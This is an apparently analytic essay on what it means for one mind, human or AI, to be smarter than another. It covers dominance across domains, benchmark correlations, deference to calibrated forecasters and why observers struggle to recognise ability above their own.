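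Another problem with weighted scores is that the abilities may not be measured on the same kind of scale. A panel of judges might rank ten poems without being able to say how much better one is than the next, while a stopwatch gives exact differences. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, cite a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that plausible conditions on combining different kinds of scale conflict. Even a numerical score may give little more than an order. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out, scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test doesn't make someone 50% better at maths than a person who scored 4.

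### The sceptics of a single scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He pointed out that nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do.

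This doesn't make the concept meaningless. Size has three dimensions, but a shipping container is still bigger than a shoebox because it is longer, wider and higher. Kelly's squirrel gives us little reason to doubt that we are smarter than squirrels, but it shows that we aren't better than squirrels on every dimension. That is a good reason to allow a few exceptions, as Bostrom does with "virtually all".

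Kelly also predicted that no single system will outperform us at everything we do, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. Such trade-offs limit what engineers can build with a given amount of resources. A modern phone is a compromise between dozens of functions, but it beats a 1970s calculator at arithmetic and a 1990s digital camera at photography. An AI system with enough computing power could likewise be a compromise and still beat humans in every domain.

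In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that there is no uniquely correct way to list and weight all the possible goals and environments. A system might score 3.56 overall on one model of intelligence and get a very different score on another that is about as plausible. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. On their view, one absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, nor does a high IQ score prove that it is generally capable.

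Their argument counts against placing every mind on one line, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. They make one themselves when they call chess machines narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and that comparison holds even if the weights change. They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as our minds are built differently from AI. If so, a system that beats us in virtually every domain may never be built, but the definition would still make sense.

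### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected the idea of general intelligence in December 2025. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, saying "We suck" at it because we don't have the memory to search through enough moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering,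 had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. They added that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether to set limits on time and memory. LeCun's side has the stronger argument for ranking minds. Without limits, any two systems that can run every program can do all the same things, so Hassabis's notion of generality ranks a slow computer equal to a fast one. Differences in intelligence appear only when time and memory are limited. LeCun's remarks about chess don't count against ranking, since he readily says that computers play it better than Carlsen.

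### The no-free-lunch theorems

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. According to Wolpert's summary in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), all algorithms perform equally well on average if all problems are equally likely. Under that assumption, average performance gives no basis for ranking one algorithm above another.

If a machine sees the first two digits of a string of three zeros and ones, and all eight possible strings are equally likely, the third digit will be 1 half of the time, whatever the first two are. Any rule for predicting the third digit is therefore right half of the time. If we judged minds by their accuracy on this task, no mind could be smarter than another.

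The theorems assume that all problems are equally likely, but Wolpert warns against reading them as support for that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows how strange the assumption is. Under it, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Intelligence would be useless in such a world because no one could learn from past experience.

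Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the answers in any problem must always produce another problem in the set. Neighbouring points on real maps usually have similar heights, so a climber looking for the highest point does better by walking uphill than by wandering at random. That advantage would disappear if the set also included every scrambled version of each map, but people don't need to search those. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

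This reply shows that some minds can be better than others at real tasks. It doesn't produce a single ranking, because ranking minds that are good at different real tasks still requires deciding how much each task counts.

### What Good and Bostrom need

Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't need a single scale of intelligence. Good's machine has to far surpass every human at all intellectual activities, which is dominance by a wide margin. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, so his definition requires only near-dominance. Under both definitions, we can compare the machine with people at chemistry, then at law, without deciding how much chemistry is worth a given amount of law. The word "far" requires some measure of distance within each domain, but not one that works across domains.

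Near-dominance can't always rank minds. Suppose it means being ahead in at least 17 of 20 domains. If A is ahead of B in 17 and B is ahead of C in 17, A may be ahead of C in only 14. Cycles, in which each system near-dominates the next and the last near-dominates the first, are also possible, but only long ones. No system can be better at chemistry than itself, so at least one comparison in the cycle must be an exception for chemistry, and the same is true of every other domain. Each comparison allows at most three exceptions, so covering 20 domains takes at least seven comparisons, and therefore seven systems. The problem doesn't arise when comparing only a machine and a human reference group.

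How we divide tasks into domains matters more. A machine may be better than people at mathematics as a whole but worse at one kind of geometry puzzle. The more finely we divide tasks, the harder it is for the machine to be better in every domain. Splitting a domain also changes what counts as winning in 17 out of 20 domains.

A wide margin makes dominance much more likely, even for an uneven mind. Suppose a system's lead over the best humans averages 2 standard deviations of human performance across ten domains, but varies between domains with a standard deviation of 2. If the variation follows a bell curve and is independent between domains, the system has about an 18% chance of leading in all ten. If the average lead rises to 6 and the variation stays the same, the chance rises to about 99%. If the variation triples along with the lead, the chance stays at about 18%. Much of the disagreement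 between Bostrom and the sceptics is about whether AI systems' unevenness grows as fast as their average lead as they improve.

### Do abilities rise together?

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have found this across many tests and populations, and that a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Psychologists still dispute whether the factor reflects one underlying capacity or summarises many overlapping ones. Either way, the correlations make "smarter than" more useful for comparing people, because different ways of weighting the abilities will more often produce the same ranking.

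Even when abilities are positively correlated, most pairs of people can't be ranked by dominance. If ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people dominates the other is 2/11, or about 18%. If the abilities were independent, the chance would be only 1 in 512.

Scores on different AI benchmarks are even more closely correlated. Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of this reflects progress, since later models are better at nearly everything, but the figure was still 77% after he removed the trend over time. In *Benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI found a median rank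 correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. If ten benchmarks were correlated at about 0.73, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all ten roughly two times in five.

These correlations don't prove that AI systems have one general ability. Krakauer points out that the systems learn from overlapping data, and that companies optimise their models for well-known benchmarks. There are also signs of specialisation. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. This would suggest that unevenness is growing, but there were only seven models in each group. By contrast, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) finds that the AI systems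 it compares have broadly the same profile, strong on language and factual memory and weak on planning, and differ mainly in overall level.

It often makes sense to rank AI models against each other. Ranking them against people is harder, because a correlation between abilities within one group doesn't show how to compare that group with another. Among cars, acceleration and top speed go together, and the same may be true of boats, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether a car is better than a boat. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which extends a measure that combines many benchmarks into one score, calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put humans and AI on a single axis. Some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models, so they have no single level of difficulty.

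*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) shows how different the ability profiles of people and language models can be. It confirms that a general factor runs through the benchmark scores of 156 models, and then compares ten models with 11 people on a memory game. The player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People had trouble remembering what they had seen. They scored about 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and nearly 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record but had trouble using it, and several scored close to zero. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received the same information in words as well as pictures.

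Such gaps may not last. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) attributes AI's uneven abilities to missing training data. Some brain functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking, shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a system that learns from records of behaviour picks up little of them. If that is right, training on data about the brain could make AI's abilities more even. Mineault proposes this as a research direction and has not yet shown that it works.

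### Which comparisons have an answer

We can say which of two minds is more intelligent in one domain once we fix the test, and which is more intelligent overall if one dominates the other. We can also say whether one nearly dominates the other once we fix the domains, the margin and the number of exceptions allowed. "Superintelligent" can therefore have a definite meaning even if most pairs of minds cannot be ranked on a common scale.

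When each mind is better in some domains, which one ranks as smarter depends on how much weight each domain gets, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose system A scores 90 at proof and 50 at planning, while system B scores 60 and 70. A has the higher weighted average whenever proof gets more than 40% of the weight. A mathematics department that hasn't settled on an exact weight for proof, but would put it between half and nine-tenths, can still say that A is smarter for its purposes. A shipping company that would never give proof more than a quarter of the weight can say the same of B.

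The question of which system is smarter overall has no answer for someone with no reason to prefer the department's weights to the company's. D'Ambrosio and Hedden would probably say that one system is at least as smart as the other but that it is indeterminate which. Someone who relies on dominance would say that neither is at least as smart as the other. More testing can't settle the question on either view, because both systems' scores are already known.

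## What is it to believe that another mind is smarter than you?

The mathematics department could choose system A because it already had both systems' scores. People who call another mind smarter than their own often have no scores, and by their own account they couldn't have produced the other mind's answers. This makes their belief look paradoxical. If a chess beginner knew which moves a grandmaster would choose, she could play them herself and be just as good. If she doesn't know, it isn't obvious what she believes when she believes he is better.

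Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge on trying to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. A novelist can tell readers that a character is a genius, but still has to think of whatever the genius says.

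### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what we expect to happen when we believe another mind is smarter than ours. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win. The more probability he puts on that result, the better he thinks Kasparov is.

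Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty". The stronger we think a chess player is, the surer we are of the game's result and the less sure we are of the player's next move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the moves become harder to predict because anyone who could work out Deep Blue's moves without a machine's help could play at least as well as Deep Blue.

Believing that another mind is smarter than you is different from simply not knowing what it will do, as an example from Arbital shows. Suppose that on every turn you write down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random using your probabilities. You then have identical expectations about each program's next move, but you expect a much easier game against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something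 you missed and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered if it makes the same move.

A belief about the grandmaster's play can be a belief about how his moves, whatever they are, relate to winning. It doesn't have to be about particular moves, as the paradox assumed. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, however, you can predict a perfect player's result and many of its moves because you already know the best play, which also means the player can't be better than you.

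### A forecast you expect to lose to

A weather forecast lets us put numbers on such a belief. A farmer thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. He knows a forecaster will say either 80% or 20%, and thinks the two are equally likely. He also believes she is calibrated, meaning that it rains on 80% of the days when she says 80% and on 20% of the days when she says 20%.

We can score a forecast by its squared error. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, take the difference between the forecast and what happened, and square it. The farmer's 50% is always off by 0.5, so his squared error is 0.25. When the forecaster says 80%, she is off by 0.2 on the wet days and 0.8 on the dry ones, so her expected squared error is

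$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

It is also 0.16 when she says 20%. The farmer therefore expects her to beat him, although he doesn't know which number she will give.

| Forecast | Squared error the farmer expects |
|---|---|
| His own 50% | 0.25 |
| 80%, chosen now | 0.34 |
| 20%, chosen now | 0.34 |
| 80% or 20%, chosen by tossing a coin | 0.34 |
| Whichever number the forecaster gives | 0.16 |

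The farmer expects 80% and 20%, each taken by itself, to do worse than his own number, so he has no reason to switch to either today. He expects the forecaster to do better than he does because she will tend to say 80% before wet days and 20% before dry ones. The coin is the equivalent of RandomBlue. It gives each number as often as she does, but regardless of the weather.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) builds this distinction into its notation. It uses one kind of symbol for the expert's opinions, "whatever they are", and another for a particular set of opinions that someone could write down today. The farmer's belief is about the forecaster's opinions, whatever they are, so he can hold it without knowing what the forecaster will conclude.

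The arithmetic is the same whether the forecaster has better information than the farmer or is better at reading identical charts. If her lead comes only from satellite pictures that the farmer doesn't have, it is weak evidence that she is more intelligent.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky also proposed a stricter standard. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". This applies to both its estimates and its choices. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could, it could have used the same reasoning to correct the estimate. The entry compares this with share prices in a busy market, which are often wrong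 but hard for anyone to outguess.

Efficiency is relative to a person but doesn't depend on who is judging, just like "taller than Anna". An ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because any move that looks like a mistake to them probably isn't one. A grandmaster with hours to think might find a real mistake, so the program may not be efficient relative to her.

An agent can be efficient relative to you without being smarter than you. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, are efficient relative to each other. An agent can also be smarter than you without being efficient. Suppose the forecaster is overconfident and says 90% and 10% when she should say 80% and 20%. The farmer can predict this error, so she isn't efficient relative to him, but her expected squared error is 0.17, well below his 0.25.

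A reader commenting under the entry objects that efficiency roughly means being "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. The example of the overconfident forecaster strengthens the objection, because a mind can be clearly better on a single question and still not be efficient on it. Efficiency is more useful as a warning against assuming that a very capable system will overlook something obvious to us.

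### Experts and gurus

Philosophers who study deference ask how one should respond to the opinions of someone more reliable. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which concerns deference to one's own future self. If you suppose that tomorrow you will put the chance of rain at 25%, then on that supposition you should put it at 25% now.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, applies the same rule to other people. You treat an adviser as an expert if, on the supposition that she has the probabilities P′, you adopt them yourself:

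$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H)$$

H is any claim within her field. The farmer treats his calibrated forecaster this way. But Elga points out that it involves deferring both to her information and to her judgement, and that either may let you down. A man may expect to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive, which is no reason to be confident now. A forecaster may have excellent judgement but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5%, you should believe what she would believe if you told her. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a guru. If X is your extra information, the rule becomes

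$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

You can think that someone is a much better judge than you and still be right to reject her actual opinion, because a smarter person may not know everything you know.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to treat anyone as an expert or a guru, because both require accepting the adviser's opinion whatever it is. If your forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that something is wrong with her. He therefore also describes a weaker attitude, in which you count someone as your epistemic superior on an issue if, before thinking it through, you expect that she would be more likely than you to be right if you disagreed. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by "she is smarter than me about this", and it still allows you to reject her absurd predictions.

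### Letting someone else decide

Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of decisions. You defer to someone if, for any decision you might face, you would rather use their probabilities than your own, while still judging the gains and losses yourself.

Suppose the farmer must decide today whether to cut his hay tomorrow. He gains £450 if he cuts it and the day is dry, loses £550 if he cuts it and it rains, and gets nothing if he waits. At a 50% chance of rain, cutting would lose him £50 on average, so he would wait. If he lets the calibrated forecaster decide, she will tell him to wait when she thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and to cut when she thinks it is 20%. Cutting on the 20% days brings in £250 on average, and those days come up half the time, so he expects to make £125 by leaving the decision to her.

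This is closely related to a theorem published in 1967 by I. J. Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine two years earlier. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains, Good proved that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931. In symbols, if *e* is what the evidence might turn out to be, *a* is an available action and U is its payoff,

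$$\sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a} E[U(a) \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_{a} E[U(a)]$$

The left side is the payoff you expect if you look before choosing, and the right side is the payoff you expect if you choose now. Looking can't lower your expected payoff, because you could always ignore what you saw. For the farmer, the left side is £125 and the right side is zero. If he treats the forecaster as an expert, he will adopt her number when he hears it, so letting her decide is the same as hearing her forecast and deciding for himself. It follows from Good's theorem that he can't expect to lose by letting her decide.

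The two differ when he wouldn't adopt her number exactly. Suppose four situations are equally likely. In one, the forecaster is certain it will be dry, and in another she is certain it will rain. She is right both times. In the other two, she puts the chance of a dry day at 60%, but only one of them is dry. The farmer knows that her 60% should be 50%.

| How the farmer decides | What he expects to gain |
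|---|---|
| By his own judgement now | £0 |
| He lets the forecaster decide | £87.50 |
| He hears her forecast, then decides | £112.50 |

He does better by letting her decide than by relying on his present judgement, and best by listening to her and correcting her 60%. Thinking that someone is a better judge than you therefore doesn't commit you to copying them, and you may still have something to add.

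Dorst and colleagues proved that preferring an adviser's probabilities for every decision is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. On learning that her estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate must also be at least *t*:

$$E_{\text{you}}[X \mid E_{\text{adviser}}(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

The forecaster in the table passes the test on questions about rain. If the farmer learns only that she puts the chance of a dry day at 60% or more, he should put that chance at two-thirds.

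They also proved that total trust is equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A reasonable measure is one on which you always expect your own estimate to score better than any other particular number, as the farmer does with his 50%. Squared error is one such measure, but doing better on it alone isn't enough for total trust. The overconfident forecaster beats the farmer on squared error, 0.17 to 0.25, and he could safely let her decide about his hay. But suppose a neighbour with the same beliefs would gain £150 by cutting on a dry day and lose £850 by cutting on a wet one. When the forecaster says there is a 10% chance of rain, cutting looks worthwhile on her figures. The true chance is 20%, so cutting loses £50 on average. Since she says 10% half of the time, the neighbour would lose an average of £25 by letting her decide,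 and should wait instead.

She can therefore be more accurate than an observer on average, but it may still be unwise for the observer to trust her with every decision. Before handing over high-stakes decisions, the observer needs to know how she does at the extremes.

### Experts who doubt themselves

A mind may be smarter than yours without being sure of it. Dorst and colleagues call such experts modest, and they show that the reflection principle doesn't work for them. Their example is abstract, but we can retell it with two forecasters, Vera and Walt. The farmer knows that one is better than the other but has no idea which. If Vera is better, she is 90% sure of it, and if Walt is better, he is 80% sure of it.

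Now suppose the farmer learns that the better forecaster is 90% sure that Vera is the better one. Of the two, only Vera would hold that opinion if she were better, so he can be certain that she is. The reflection principle requires him to adopt the better forecaster's 90%, so he can't follow it. But he still has good reason to defer, because the better forecaster's opinion on the question, whoever that is, is closer to the truth than his own 50%.

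Under a popular repair, the farmer adopts the opinion that the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This removes the contradiction but is too permissive. Suppose instead that the better forecaster, whichever one that is, is 80% sure that the other is better. After learning the truth, that forecaster would be certain of it, so the repaired principle is satisfied. But if the farmer let the better forecaster bet for him on which of them was better, he would lose every time. The test of letting someone else decide correctly favours the better forecaster's opinion in the first case and the farmer's own in the second.

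### Better at some decisions only

In practice, we usually defer to others only on certain questions. Dorst and colleagues point out that we trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. To cover such cases, they limit their account to decisions whose results depend only on the question at issue.

Preferring someone's judgement for every possible decision is much like dominance, and it too leaves many pairs of minds unranked. If the farmer trusts the forecaster about rain and himself about hay prices, he doesn't prefer either person's judgement for every decision, though he can still believe that she is smarter about rain.

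A decision can depend on several questions, and one person may not be the better judge of all of them. Whether to cut the hay depends on the price it will fetch as well as the chance of rain. Her 20% for rain combined with his own estimate of the price may be better than either person's judgement alone. If he hands her the whole decision, her choice won't draw on his better knowledge of prices, and it may be worse than his even though she is better at forecasting rain.

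### Able but not honest

So far, we have assumed that the forecaster tells the farmer what she really thinks. Suppose instead that she may swap her numbers, saying 80% when she believes 20% and the reverse. Her honest reports have an expected squared error of 0.16, and the swapped ones 0.52. The farmer expects her reports, taken at face value, to beat his own forecast of 50% only if he is more than 75% sure that she is honest.

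Her ability is the same throughout. The farmer can still believe that her private opinion is better than his and be right not to act on what she tells him. If he were certain that she was swapping the numbers, he could swap them back and benefit fully from her skill.

Yudkowsky's belief about Kasparov takes for granted that Kasparov wants to win. Read the Sequences makes this assumption explicit in its example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, provided that your friend knows the city, can plan a route and wants you to catch your flight. Only the first two conditions are matters of ability, and a higher estimate of your friend's intelligence gives you no more reason to expect the third.

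### Having the belief and having evidence for it

The forecaster example shows that the farmer's belief is coherent, but the belief could still be false, because he assumed that she was calibrated. If he assumed the same about an astrologer, he would again expect a squared error of 0.16. If the astrologer's numbers had no connection with the weather and it rained on half of the days, the actual average would be 0.34. The farmer could discover this by keeping a record of forecasts and results, but not by examining his own beliefs.

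Elga separates the question of how competent an adviser is from the question of what to do with her opinion once you have decided how competent she is. He answers only the second, calling the first "huge, difficult, and domain-specific". But he does argue that disagreement alone is no evidence about which of two minds is better. In his example, two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of horse races without learning the official results. If one of them considers himself 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements he would credit himself with about 70 correct calls and his friend with 30. He would conclude that he was the better judge without having checked a single result. Favouring his friend each time would be just as baseless.

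Elga's account of political arguments shows how hard it can be to find independent evidence. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have already discussed related questions, such as whether humans have souls, and Ann thinks Beth got most of them wrong. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as an equal on the subject, however clever and well informed she is. Elga considers this reasonable, and by Ann's own standards it is. But if Beth is the better judge, Ann has counted Beth's correct answers against her wherever the two disagreed.

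## Why might an observer miss a mind above their own?

Ann counted Beth's answers as wrong wherever they differed from her own. Anyone who judges this way will notice mistakes they would have avoided, but will also count a correct answer as a mistake whenever their own answer is wrong. People may therefore be good at judging how far below them someone is, but bad at judging how far above.

Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, a dialogue about self-control. Critias suggests that this virtue is knowing what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates argues that someone who had this knowledge but knew no medicine couldn't tell a real doctor from a pretender, because they would have to judge what the doctor says and does about health and disease, and only another doctor could do that.

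Socrates leaves out what happens to the patients. If two healers each treat 100 people for the same fever, and 80 of one healer's patients recover but only 50 of the other's, a layman can count the recoveries without knowing any medicine. The count could mislead him if the more successful healer had turned away the sickest people, and he can't count effects that take decades to appear.

Paul Graham described the same asymmetry in his essay *Beating the Averages* (2001). He imagines a programmer who uses a middling programming language called Blub. She can see that weaker languages lack features she uses every day. When she looks at more powerful languages, she sees only odd extra features she has never needed, and she misses their value because she has learned to think in Blub.

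The Blub programmer is sometimes right to dismiss a strange feature, because it may be useless. Graham's own story also suggests that she could recognise a more powerful language by its results, even without understanding it. His company wrote its software in Lisp, which he considered the most powerful language, and he recalled copying competitors' new features within a day or two. Those competitors may not have understood Lisp, but they could see how quickly his company released features.

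In *The Level Above Mine*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that levels of intelligence more than about one standard deviation above your own start to blur together. An average person would then have trouble distinguishing between levels within the top 16% of people, while someone two standard deviations above average would have trouble only within the top 1 in 740. He calls this "a cool-sounding wild guess", and his evidence is that someone once earnestly told him he was bright and ought to go to college.

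Two of Yudkowsky's other anecdotes suggest the opposite. A friend who had read a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, and admitted that Yudkowsky didn't give him the same impression. Another acquaintance, who had worked on a maths problem with the mathematician John Conway, said Conway was more naturally intelligent than Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky was much more intelligent than both of these people, they could still tell him apart from someone even more intelligent.

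### Yegge's two horizons

In June 2026 Steve Yegge, in *The Flat Curve Society*, tried to explain why some people couldn't tell Opus 4.8 from the more capable Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. He distinguished your demand horizon, which is the hardest problem you can pose, from your discernment horizon, which is the hardest answer you can judge.

Imagine three AI models that can solve problems up to difficulty levels 5, 7 and 9, and three people who try them all.

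| Person | Hardest problem she has | Hardest answer she can judge | What she can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 4 | 9 | Nothing, because all three models solve everything she asks |
| Manager | 8 | 6 | The weakest model fails at level 6, but the other two look the same |
| Engineer | 8 | 8 | All three models differ |

The clerk has reached her demand horizon. If someone gave her a level 6 problem, she would see the weakest model fail. Yegge considers this limit harmless, because it only means your work isn't hard enough to need a better model. The manager has reached her discernment horizon. Harder problems won't help her, because she already has level 8 problems and can't mark the answers.

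The table doesn't show how well these people can solve problems themselves. If the engineer can solve only level 5 problems, she can still recognise both of the stronger models, because she can judge answers three levels above any she could produce. If people could judge only what they can do, as Socrates assumed, she couldn't tell the two models apart. How far above their own level people can recognise ability therefore depends on how much better they are at judging answers than at producing them, which varies by task.

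Yegge had worried about the discernment horizon for years, because he used to write about interviewing programmers. In *Done, and Gets Things Smart*, a post quoted in *Getting things smart* (2008), he warned employers that the usual interview also rejects people who are far better than the interviewer "along dimensions that are entirely invisible to you".

### "Superhuman means unverifiable"

Yegge concludes that everyone has a discernment horizon, and that past some level of capability nobody alive can verify a model's output, which he summarises as "Superhuman means unverifiable". He thinks such a model would be pointless to own, because you wouldn't know whether it was helping you or "walking you off a cliff".

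His own way of testing models counts against the slogan. Whenever a model fails at one of his projects, he adds the project to what he calls his pocket evals, and he tries them all on each new model. No Opus model had been able to write the part of his online game that runs in the player's browser, but Fable was writing it quickly and easily. He expects the collection to last for at least three or four more generations of models, and to show him whether they are really that smart. Even if a problem were too hard for any programmer, he could still see whether a model had solved it.

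The post *how to hire somebody better than yourself* recommends that employers set candidates a timed task of about eight hours that is so difficult the employers would fail it themselves. As long as they can easily tell a good result from a very good one, they can recognise talent far above their own. Someone who wants a house, for example, could pay ten contractors to build a shed each, for about 5% of the price of the house. The author's stepmother instead hired a contractor on her friends' recommendation, and he built her basement ceiling two feet too low. She presumably couldn't have built the basement herself, but the mistake was obvious once he had built it.

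The author's evidence for the method is only about five recommendations that turned out well. The method also works only for qualities that show up during the test. A shed can look sound for a day and rot within ten years, and the author admits having no good way to find out whether a candidate works hard. Similarly, Yegge's game could run perfectly while a security flaw exposed its players' passwords. A person may be able to judge some features of a piece of work but not others, so a single answer can lie partly beyond their discernment horizon.

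Yegge points out that you can't tell whether someone is a charlatan if they claim expertise in a field you know nothing about. So being unable to follow or verify someone's work is no evidence that it is superhuman or that they are smarter than you.

### Grading other people's tests

Psychologists have tested whether weak performers can recognise strong ones. The best-known experiment is the third study in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999). In it, 84 Cornell University students first took a 20-question grammar test. For each question, they either marked the underlined words as correct or chose one of four rewordings. The average score was 13.3.

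Several weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2, and the 19 in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4. They gave each student five tests that other participants had completed, chosen to reflect the full range of scores, and asked how many answers were correct on each. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom students by about 3.5. The correlation between a student's estimates and the true scores averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group.

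If estimates and scores follow bell curves, someone whose estimates have a correlation of 0.37 with the real scores will put two tests in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 73% for a correlation of 0.66. The bottom students could therefore see some of the differences between their peers, but seeing the other tests made no significant difference to how they rated themselves. They had placed their own performance at the 61st percentile, when it was really at the 10th. The top students raised their estimate from the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the true figure of 89.

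These results fit the idea that people can't recognise ability above their own, but they don't establish it. The bottom students mostly graded tests that were better than their own, while the top students mostly graded worse ones. The bottom students might have graded badly because the tests were better than their own, or because they knew too little grammar to grade any test well.

Dunning's later work bears more directly on how people judge those more capable than themselves. In SmartPlanet's interview *Why 40% of us think we're in the top 5%*, he described asking people to estimate other students' scores on a 20-question logic test. Nearly everyone recognised a student who had got only four right, but on average they thought that a student with a perfect score had got 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates didn't help, which suggests that they weren't just being careless.

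### Marking by your own answers

A simple rule would produce these numbers. Suppose a grader has no answer key and marks an answer as correct whenever it matches her own. A perfect student then disagrees with her on exactly the questions that she got wrong, so she gives the student her own score. If the grader gets a proportion *g* of the questions right and the student gets a proportion *t* right, the proportion she will mark as correct is, on average,

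$$g\,t + \frac{(1-g)(1-t)}{4}$$

The first term covers questions that both people get right, and the second covers questions on which they choose the same wrong answer. The second term assumes that each question has five options, that wrong answers are spread evenly over the four incorrect ones, and that the two people's mistakes are unrelated.

| Student's true score | Mark from a grader who would score 12 | Mark from a grader who would score 18 |
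|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 11 |
| 16 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 18 |

Both graders are right about the weakest student. With five options, 4 out of 20 is the expected score from guessing, because random guesses match anyone's answers about a fifth of the time. The graders differ most about the best student. The weaker grader ranks the students in the right order, but her scores show only half the real gap between them. She also can't rate any of them above herself, because she would get 20 out of 20 by her own answers.

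The order can change if people share mistakes. A student who gave the same answers as the weaker grader would have a true score of 12, but the grader would give him full marks and a perfect student only 12. If many people fall for the same tempting wrong answer, they will prefer someone who makes the same mistake to someone who doesn't.

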